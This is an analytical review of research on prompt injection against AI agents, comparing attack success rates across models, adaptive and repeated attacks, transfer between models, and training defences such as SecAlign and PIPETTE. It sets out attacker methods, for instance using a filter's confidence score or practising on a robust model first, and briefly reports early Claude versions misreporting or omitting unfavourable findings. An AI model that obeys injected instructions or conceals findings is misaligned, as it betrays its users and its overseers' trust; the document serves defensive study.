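GPT-5 followed injected instructions about three times as often as GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model from the same generation. It appears from the records that GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a legitimate step in its task. It carried out the attacker's request and then finished the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs.

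Greater capability may therefore both help and hurt. *CoDeL* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, conjectures that larger models would notice sooner when an agent strays from its task, but might also be more easily persuaded by plausible instructions because they follow instructions better. The paper tested only small models, so this remains a conjecture, but GPT-5's behaviour fits the idea that larger models are more easily persuaded.

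In the table, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each completed 92.5% of the tasks when there was no attack, but they obeyed 26.3%, 12.6% and 41.9% of injections respectively. Since the models were equally good at the tasks, some other difference between them must matter a great deal, and training is the obvious candidate.

Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between the judge's success rates and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. This is close to Gray Swan's figure, although the chart comparing the two omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

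The individual rates are less precise than they look. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 cases in which human reviewers thought the agent had obeyed. According to the judge, the rate halved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but according to the program it fell by only about a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

Smaller studies also show that newer or larger models can do worse. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, put instructions into documents and other data supplied to four models. When the software passed the data on unaltered, GPT-3.5 Turbo abandoned its task in 97% of trials and the much newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%. The rate was 68% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, a Llama model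 with 70 billion parameters obeyed every attack, while one with 8 billion resisted explicit commands to override its instructions. The smaller model still followed every attack that imitated the format of its input, so it had learned to resist only one style of attack. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen model and found that attack success rates did not fall steadily with size.

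The best evidence that size itself helps comes from a related problem. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) examined how well 21 models could learn a task from examples in the prompt that an adversary had tampered with. Among models that could do the task at all, higher-capacity models tolerated more tampering, and the paper attributes this trend to capacity rather than instruction training. But a model that is good at ignoring a few bad examples can still be bad at working out whether an instruction came from the user.

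### Large changes between versions

In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested newer models on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to show that leading models remain vulnerable. It designed the attacks to succeed against these models and advertises its high success rates. These are reasons to distrust the absolute figures as estimates of ordinary risk, but they don't obviously favour one developer over another.

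The most striking change was in xAI's Grok. Attacks succeeded in 91.4% of test cases against Grok 4.5 but only 33.3% against Grok 4.7. General ability could hardly have improved enough between such close versions to explain this, so xAI probably changed the model's training or some other part of how Grok handles untrusted text. PromptArmor doesn't say what changed.

Moonshot's rate rose instead, from 31.4% for Kimi K3 (95% margin of error 6.6 percentage points) to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro (7.1 points). If the runs were independent, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But PromptArmor reports "k=5", which presumably means five runs of each case, and runs of the same case may well have similar results. Even so, the newer model is no better and possibly much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance improves automatically.

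The results for the top-ranked models fit either explanation. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2. These are among the most capable models, but they also come from companies that can afford extensive security training. The margins of error overlap for several of them, so their exact order means little. Google's results show how quickly a developer can improve, since its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the Gray Swan competition.

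Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't necessarily carry over to prompt injection either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes a test of four leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak that FAR.AI tried, but PromptArmor's injections succeeded against it in 33.3% of cases, as often as against Grok 4.7. FAR.AI was testing safeguards as well as models, which may explain some of the difference.

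### Why comparisons between models can mislead

Companies with the most capable models also tend to work hardest on prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that developers had published by late May 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection results for four surfaces, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Publishing results is an imperfect sign of training effort, but this order roughly matches the Gray Swan competition, where Claude Opus 4.5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

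This confounding would make ability look more protective than it is. Suppose that a model's success rate changes by *a* for each extra unit of ability and by *b* for each extra unit of training against injections. If developers add *d* units of such training for each unit of ability, then a comparison that ignores training will find that the success rate changes with ability by

*a* + *bd*.

Training lowers the success rate, so *b* is negative. If *d* is positive, some of the reduction caused by training appears in the comparison as an effect of ability. Even if ability had no effect (*a* = 0), more capable models would still have lower success rates.

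The comparisons can also make ability look less protective than it is, because they measure it with science questions and academic tests. These test knowledge and reasoning, but not whether a model detects that a stranger is trying to use it. Skill at judging deception might predict resistance much better than GPQA scores do, but none of these comparisons includes a good measure of it.

Strict definitions of success also make weak models look more resistant to injections than they are. In INFUSE, the judge rated Llama-3.2-3B as influenced by injections in 29.9% of runs, but the program found concrete results in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the two figures were almost the same. Most of the Gray Swan scenarios counted only completed attacks, so they have the same bias.

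This cannot fully explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5-Nano, because the judge counted partial obedience and the difference was still threefold. But GPT-5-Nano may have read fewer of the injections if it gave up earlier or opened fewer files. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps on tasks without attacks also tended to obey more injections (*r* ≈ 0.50). Within a single model, longer runs were no more likely to end in obedience, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

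There are also too few models to settle the question. With 13 models and *r* = −0.31, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the Gray Swan results are compatible with a strong protective effect of capability, no effect or a small harmful one. A study would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31. Several of the 13 also come from the same developer and probably share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than 13 unrelated models would. The results show that capability is a poor predictor of robustness in a small and mixed group of models, although they are often summarised as showing that capability does not bring robustness.

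### Changing the training and keeping the model

A better test compares a model with a version given extra training to resist injections. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models that Meta trained to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions. They ran each model and its ordinary Llama counterpart on the same 400 combinations of task and attack.

| Model size | Success rate, ordinary Llama | Success rate, SecAlign version | Reduction |
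|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% | 55% |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% | 74% |

The larger model was no safer than the smaller one until the extra training, which cut attack success rates by more than half at both sizes. The training had a much clearer effect than a nearly ninefold increase in size, which supports the targeted-training explanation more strongly than any comparison between companies. GPT-5-Mini's gains from the training in *IH-Challenge* also support this explanation.

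The larger Llama model may have gained more from the training, but the 95% intervals for the two trained models overlap (8.7–15.0% for the smaller and 5.5–10.8% for the larger), and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. If it did gain more, that would mean ability and training reinforce each other. A more capable model might learn a general rule about whose instructions to follow, while a weaker one learns only to avoid certain phrases.

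Nguyen and colleagues also found that some models could resist attacks much better without any new training. They told five models to follow only the user's original request, which they put in brackets, and to ignore instructions in files or the output of commands. They repeated this reminder after everything the agent read. On a set of tasks and attacks chosen because agents did badly on them, the attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The models' weights had not changed, so much of the original failure must have occurred because the models did not separate the user's instructions from the others by default, even though they often could when told to.

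This is encouraging for the capability-deficit view, because developers can train models to use their judgment by default. It also suggests that ability alone may not create that default, since a model can have the necessary judgment and not use it. However, the reminder lowered Gemma-3-12B's completion rate on users' tasks by 16.9 percentage points, while raising the rate for two other models.

Both experiments used prepared attacks. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model did less well in the Gray Swan competition, where people could try new ones. Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. SecAlign's training had made an older model much safer, but not as safe as newer models whose developers had trained them in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI may have used better training, or their models may have learned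 more from training because they were more capable.

The evidence therefore favours targeted training as the main cause of the recent fall, though a model's capability may determine how much it learns from that training. If so, attack success rates will probably keep falling for developers who keep working on prompt injection, but a developer who relies on general improvements in capability could release a model that is more capable than its predecessor and easier to hijack.

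## Whether the gains hold against attackers who adapt and repeat

An injection that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Many of the falling attack success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are for a single attempt, so they are weak evidence of how models would fare against someone who makes hundreds of attempts, learns from the failures and practises on other models beforehand.

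### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the attempts before it. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three figures to compare with this formula, from a test in which Gray Swan replayed strong recorded attacks. One attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, about 38% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. (Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.)

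These figures may cover more than third-party injections. Anthropic describes one version of the test with only indirect injections and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't specify which one it is quoting. The gap between the formula and the measurements is informative either way.

As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts too high a success rate because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose that attempts succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios, and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the success rate within ten attempts is 34.0%, which is very close to what Gray Swan measured, and it can never exceed 63% however many attempts are made.

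Three measurements can't show that the remaining 37% of scenarios are safe, however. The data fit just as well if attempts succeed 7.9% of the time in 59% of the scenarios and 0.1% of the time in the other 41%. The two possibilities differ only for attackers who make more than 100 attempts:

| Attempts | Measured | All scenarios equally vulnerable | 63% vulnerable, 37% immune | 59% vulnerable, 41% nearly immune |
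|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% | 63.0% | 85.0% |

Repetition therefore helps a patient attacker a lot in a weak scenario but much less in a strong one. At a 7.5% success rate per attempt, nine attempts give an even chance of success. An attacker who can choose targets will look for the weak scenarios, where the average of 4.7% understates the danger.

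The gap between predicted and measured success rates is smaller on Gray Swan's newer benchmark. The formula predicts that attackers succeed within 15 attempts about 3% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 7.2% against Opus 4.8, while the measured rates quoted by Schneier on Security are 2.0% and 5.5%. But a patient attacker could try more than 15 times, and these results don't show how the success rates would change with further attempts.

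### Attackers who learn from failure

An adaptive attacker's later attempts should be better than the early ones. Success rates would then climb faster over repeated attempts than they do on a fixed benchmark, where the recorded attacks don't improve between attempts.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 by giving Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, up to 200 attempts at each scenario. In coding, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and Shade succeeded within 200 attempts in 10.0% of scenarios. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17.7% and 70.0%. The newer model's rate was therefore about 60 times lower for a single attempt but only seven times lower over 200 attempts. Part of this difference arises because Sonnet 4.5's rate could not exceed 100%. Even so, single-attempt rates exaggerate how much the newer model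 improves protection against a persistent attacker.

Safeguards can become less effective in the same way. In computer use with extended thinking on, they reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt against Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, Shade broke 85.7% of the scenarios without safeguards and 92.9% with them. The difference is probably one scenario out of 14, so it doesn't show that the safeguards did harm, but they no longer helped. They did better with Opus 4.5 when extended thinking was off, where they halved the share of broken scenarios from 28.6% to 14.3%.

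With extended thinking on, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in computer use, even without safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the test and said it would develop stronger attacks. Three months later, its report on Opus 4.6 gave a rate of 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The test probably accounts for much of this change. Between the two reports, the single-attempt rate against Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on also rose, from 14.2% to 41.8%, although that model was already on the market and presumably hadn't changed. (With thinking off, its rate fell from 28.4% to 19.0%, so the new test wasn't harder in every respect.)

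Other developers published less about persistent attackers at that time. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no comparable figures, but an outside test by the company Promptfoo found that jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attacks could span several turns of conversation. The increase may be smaller for injections, because the sender of a malicious email often can't see the model's replies and build on them, as someone attempting a jailbreak can.

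### Twelve defences that had looked nearly perfect

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on adaptation. Its team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences deal mainly with jailbreaks, and the others deal wholly or partly with prompt injections.

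| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off parts of the input, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both injection defences |
| Training | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for the fourth |
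| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that an injection should disturb | 95% for one defence; the other failed in every case |

All the attacks followed the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the most promising and using those to produce new ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the best attacks so far. In another, a language model learned through reinforcement learning to write attacks. The researchers also used a method that calculates from a model's internals which changes to the text would help, and ran an online competition in which more than 500 people searched for attacks by hand.

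The attacks adapted by using whatever information the defence exposed. Against a filter, the search used the filter's confidence score to look for text that the filter would score as harmless but that would still mislead the agent. MELON, one of the secret-knowledge defences, runs the agent a second time with a different request and treats any repeated action as a sign of injection. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without a description of this method and 95% of the time with one.

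The result for training is especially hard to reconcile with the capability-deficit view. Nguyen and colleagues had found that Meta's SecAlign training cut the success rate of prepared attacks by more than half. The standard attacks in AgentDojo reportedly succeeded against the trained model only 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96% and concluded that the training gave essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker. The model had apparently learned to resist particular attacks without learning whose instructions to follow.

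People were still better than automated search at getting past the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

The study shows only so much about real risk. Its figures describe the outcome of a long search, so they are closer to rates per scenario than per attempt. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and said they weren't studying how hard each defence was to break. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can break it by running for 24 hours. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of security, but an attacker who hopes to steal a few hundred dollars might not pay for the cluster.

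The study is also weaker evidence against the kind of training OpenAI uses for Atlas. The defences that failed were trained on weak attacks or on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, the training that produced real robustness generated strong new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI similarly keeps searching for attacks on each updated agent.

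### Practising on one model and attacking another

An attacker may be able to develop an attack privately, on the same model or a different one, and send the victim's agent only the version that works. That would avoid hundreds of attempts against the agent itself, where repeated failures might attract attention.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well injections carry over between models. It combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injections that used various forms of persuasion, on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon, from an existing test environment called REAL. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Injections succeeded in 80 of 630 attempts (13%) against GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models, and in 43% of attempts against DeepSeek-R1, the least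 resistant.

The injections that had beaten GPT-5 also beat the other models 73.8% to 90.0% of the time, averaging 82.5%. The lowest rate, 73.8%, was for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 17% for the whole set of injections. Injections that had beaten DeepSeek-R1 worked on the other models only 39.1% of the time on average. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can practise on the most robust model and expect the injections that succeed to work on weaker ones. The public competition on Gray Swan's platform showed the same pattern with newer models.

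Some of this carry-over may come from an easy placement rather than from anything the injections said. It would help an attacker either way, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models share a deep flaw. Of the 80 injections that beat GPT-5, 77 used a button, and buttons also worked much better than links on the other models. In a controlled comparison on one email task, buttons succeeded 46–66% of the time, depending on the model, and links 6–9%.

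Korgul and colleagues also found that adapting an attack can take little effort. On two vulnerable tasks, they changed at most a fifth of each injection's text so that it referred to what the user wanted. Across the six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. Against GPT-5, they rose only from one to two on the calendar task and stayed at zero on the food-delivery task. In this small sample, the strongest model was much less sensitive to a simple adaptation, as the capability-deficit view would predict.

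### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

Developers respond to successful attacks by training models on them, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks often didn't produce a better defence. It used two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which are language models that learn to write injections by reinforcement learning. On the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it at least once in 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working attacks.

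The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. Two of these revised their injections over about 250 attempts per task. The researchers did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tried two ways of training. One rewarded the model for completing the user's task without obeying the injection, and the other trained it to copy the actions it would have taken without an attack. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, as a share of 40 test tasks. PIPETTE is the researchers' own generator, which is designed for variety.

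| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models, but it gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps were only one or two tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish that larger collections are generally worse, but it does show that a large number of successful attacks doesn't reliably indicate a good defence.

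He et al. think the main problem is repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, it can earn rewards by using it on task after task. Both generators had incentives to vary their output, but those incentives measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to 32 recurring strategies. Another model then scores, from 0 to 1, how completely the known strategies explain a new attack. The generator earns an extra reward of

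success × (1 − score),

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A reworded copy of an old attack therefore earns almost nothing extra, and neither does a novel attack that doesn't work.

This collection gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups. It was also the largest, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of size. But it was less than a fifth larger than PISmith's for either model, which seems unlikely to explain such large improvements. The novelty scores are a bigger weakness, because He and colleagues haven't checked the model that produces them against human judgment.

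In their complete method, He and colleagues also train the agent to check whether a text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. They gave two adaptive attackers about 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks, chosen because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them against Qwen3-4B. After training, the attackers succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the tasks across the three models tested this way. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the stronger attacker's success rate fell from 92.5% before training to 10.0% after it. This is good evidence that training can help against an attacker who adapts, at least up to a point.

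The attackers, however, ran on models of only 4 billion parameters. One used the same kind of search as Nasr and colleagues but broke only 12.5% of tasks on a Llama model with SecAlign training, compared with the 96% they reported for SecAlign. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that a stronger attacker might also do considerably better against PIPETTE. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget could raise their figures.

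Better resistance sometimes had side effects. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after the full training (65%, up from 62%), but a larger Qwen model completed fewer of its users' tasks under adaptive attack (about 90%, down from 97.5%). A model that learns to disregard suspicious text may also fail to tell its user about text that matters. Anthropic found that early versions of Opus 4.5, in two simulated tests, misreported or left out things they had found, including unfavourable search results about Anthropic's own safety work. Anthropic thinks its measures against prompt injection best explain this.

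### Which side gains more from better models

More capable models strengthen attackers too, so developers hope to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Developers have some advantages because they can use unreleased models and train attacker models that never refuse. He et al. found that safety-trained models often declined to write injections, and instead used public versions of small open models with the refusals removed. Outsiders can do the same, but if the strongest models refuse to help them, they have to work with weaker ones.

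Developers could still lose despite this lead, since an outsider needs only one weakness that the developers missed. Automated testing may also become less informative as models improve. He and colleagues suggest that after one round of training, a generator might succeed too rarely to learn anything in a second round. Outsiders who rely on similar tools would face the same difficulty, so skilled people would matter more on both sides.

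Progress can also stall for a model generation. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI had described its automated attacker months earlier. GPT-6 Astra then did much better than Sol on a later version of the benchmark.

What matters to attackers is whether a working injection is worth its cost. Suppose that preparing an attack costs *F*, that the attacker can reuse it against *n* victims, and that each attempt against a victim costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. Since it takes 1/*q* attempts on average to succeed, the expected cost per successful theft is roughly

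*F*/*n* + *c*/*q*.

The attack is profitable if this is less than the attacker's expected gain. Training lowers *q* and may raise *F*, but cheaper and better attacking models lower both *F* and *c*. If an injection works on every copy of an agent, *n* can be so large that even an expensive search costs little per victim.

To show that the problem is becoming negligible, people who hold the capability-deficit view would need evidence that the cost of a successful attack rises with each generation of models, and rises faster than what the attacker could gain. The attackers in that comparison would need the best tools available at each date, because old attacks make new models look safer than they are. People who hold the structural view would need to show that the cost levels off within reach of ordinary criminals, however much developers train their models. It isn't enough to show that someone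 with a large budget can always find an attack, which is about as far as *The Attacker Moves Second* goes.

Results published in 2026 give a rough idea of how many attempts a successful attack takes, which partly determines its cost. In the public competition, people needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5, but only about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Anthropic's coding tests without safeguards, Shade needed an average of about 14 attempts per success against Opus 4.8 and nearly 180 against Opus 5. At the same price per attempt, a successful attack on Opus 5 would cost roughly 13 times as much, but a 13-fold drop in that price would cancel the increase.

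Average success rates may greatly overstate how much harder a newer model is to attack for someone who knows where it is weak. In computer use, all of Shade's successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, where it needed about 13 attempts on average. Against Opus 4.8, Shade succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios, and the weakest of these must have taken seven attempts or fewer on average. The average success rate fell about thirteenfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but these figures show only that the number of attempts needed in the weakest scenario rose by a factor of about two or more.

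## What adversarial examples and jailbreaks show about robustness and scale

When Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection, researchers had already spent ten years trying to make image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation. Jailbreaks have a shorter history, but they involve the same language models that agents run on. Both problems provide a longer record than injections do of how robustness changed as models grew and developers worked on defences. How well that record predicts what will happen with injections depends on how closely an injection resembles either problem.

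### A small change that flips the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier *f* takes an image *x*, made up of *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a label. To make it return a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would do so:

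minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the overall size of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with an optimisation method that follows the gradient, which is how much the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The method worked for every network and every image they tried. In one set of altered photographs, a well-known network labelled every picture an ostrich.

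Random noise caused far fewer errors than changes chosen to mislead a particular network. When noise made images of handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large made the network misclassify every image. Many of these altered images also fooled networks with a different design, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

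In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of neural networks. Roughly, the effects of many small changes add up, so changing thousands of pixels by an invisible amount, each in the most harmful direction, can affect the network's output more than the content of the picture does. On this account, a network can be excellent at recognising ordinary pictures and still be easy to fool.

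### Training against the worst case

The natural remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answer for the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* ∈ *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

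Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker picks a change *δ* from a set *S* of permitted changes to make the error *L* as large as possible. The developer picks the network's weights *θ* to make that worst-case error as small as possible on average. If the error were close to zero, no permitted attack could succeed.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the attack by changing the image in several small steps, each in the direction that raised the error, and pulling it back within the permitted limits after each one. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker move each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network trained this way labelled 45.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a similar network trained normally.

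Network size mattered a great deal in these experiments, but mostly in combination with the training. Small networks trained against the strong attack learned nothing useful and put every picture in the same class, while larger ones could be trained this way. Training against a weak attack worked poorly at any size. Networks trained on large changes found in a single step learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to one that took several steps. Meta's SecAlign seems to have failed in a similar way, since it resisted AgentDojo's standard injections but failed against nearly every adaptive one.

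Mądry and colleagues thought their results put secure networks "within reach". Other researchers published many defences at about the same time and claimed much better results for several of them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked by denying attackers a usable gradient, but the network was still as easy to fool for anyone who found another way to search for adversarial images. Some defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step with no meaningful gradient. The cleaned image was nearly the same as the original, so the researchers ran the real cleaning step but calculated the gradient as if it had done nothing. Against defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

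Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry's method attacks the network as hard as possible while training it, and Athalye and colleagues could not get its accuracy below 47%, close to what its developers had claimed. The other method kept 15%.

### The record on CIFAR-10

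In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures each and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, it reduces to

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

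where *L* is a measure of error that includes performance under attack, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but *E* remains however large they become.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose an efficient combination of network size and data, then trained a network on 500 million samples. It labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous record under attack was 71.07%. The formula also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%. Even approaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, hundreds of millions of times what their network needed. They estimated that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

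The team then checked whether people would do better. Three members labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record network. If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures to be invalid tests because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those pictures, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%.

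The human figures are rough because they come from only three researchers on the same team. The attack also targeted the network, so the comparison doesn't show how people would do against pictures designed to fool them. It does suggest that much of the predicted ceiling comes from the test itself. But about 72% of the network's failures were on pictures the team considered valid, and the obstacle there is the enormous resources needed to improve the network.

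The record has hardly moved since. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposed changing already trained networks to raise it, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network from Bartoldson's team first on RobustBench, the main public ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ranking's main category, all published between 2018 and 2024. The lack of newer entries doesn't prove that progress has stopped, since researchers may have lost interest in CIFAR-10 as they turned to language models. Still, Zaremba and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini's 2024 summary of the field, that researchers had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

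Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from about 46% to 74% in seven years, so Carlini's verdict is too harsh if it means that nothing improved. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, Zaremba and colleagues cite a model that reached 71% after adversarial training on about 5 billion examples, although attackers could change each pixel only half as much as on CIFAR-10. These gains required specialised training on a very large scale. Meanwhile, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to nearly 100%, but attacks could still fool the best defended network on about a quarter of the pictures.

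### Language models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a similar study on language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of their tasks asked a model to classify text, for instance as spam or not. The attacker searched for a short string of tokens, usually meaningless to a person, that changed the model's answer when added to the text. This attack is more like an adversarial example in words than a typical jailbreak. It also resembles injection in that the hostile text sits inside material the model has to process.

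Before adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another in the same family was easier to fool. When the models judged which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

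Adversarial training had a much more reliable effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level, though each round took more compute. They were also more resistant when the attacker put the string somewhere new. Large models kept most of their resistance when the string came 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, but no model kept it reliably when the string came first.

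The researchers also compared how much each side had to spend. Suppose a developer spends *D* on adversarial training, and an attacker then needs to spend *A* to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly follow

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*, with *s* < 1.

If the developer doubles *D*, the attacker can keep the same success rate by multiplying *A* by 2^*s*, which is less than two. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size tested. But the whole curve shifted in the developer's favour for larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, defence could eventually take less compute than attack. This is a long extrapolation from small models and simple tasks, though it is one of the few quantitative reasons to think that scale might help defenders in the end, provided they keep up the training.

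### Robustness from more reasoning

Longer reasoning can make models somewhat more robust to jailbreaks as well as injections. Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people try to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. Testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between were about the same (15.6 to 16.8). When the researchers retried successful attacks at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. The extra reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is a useful gain but far from enough to make jailbreaking impractical.

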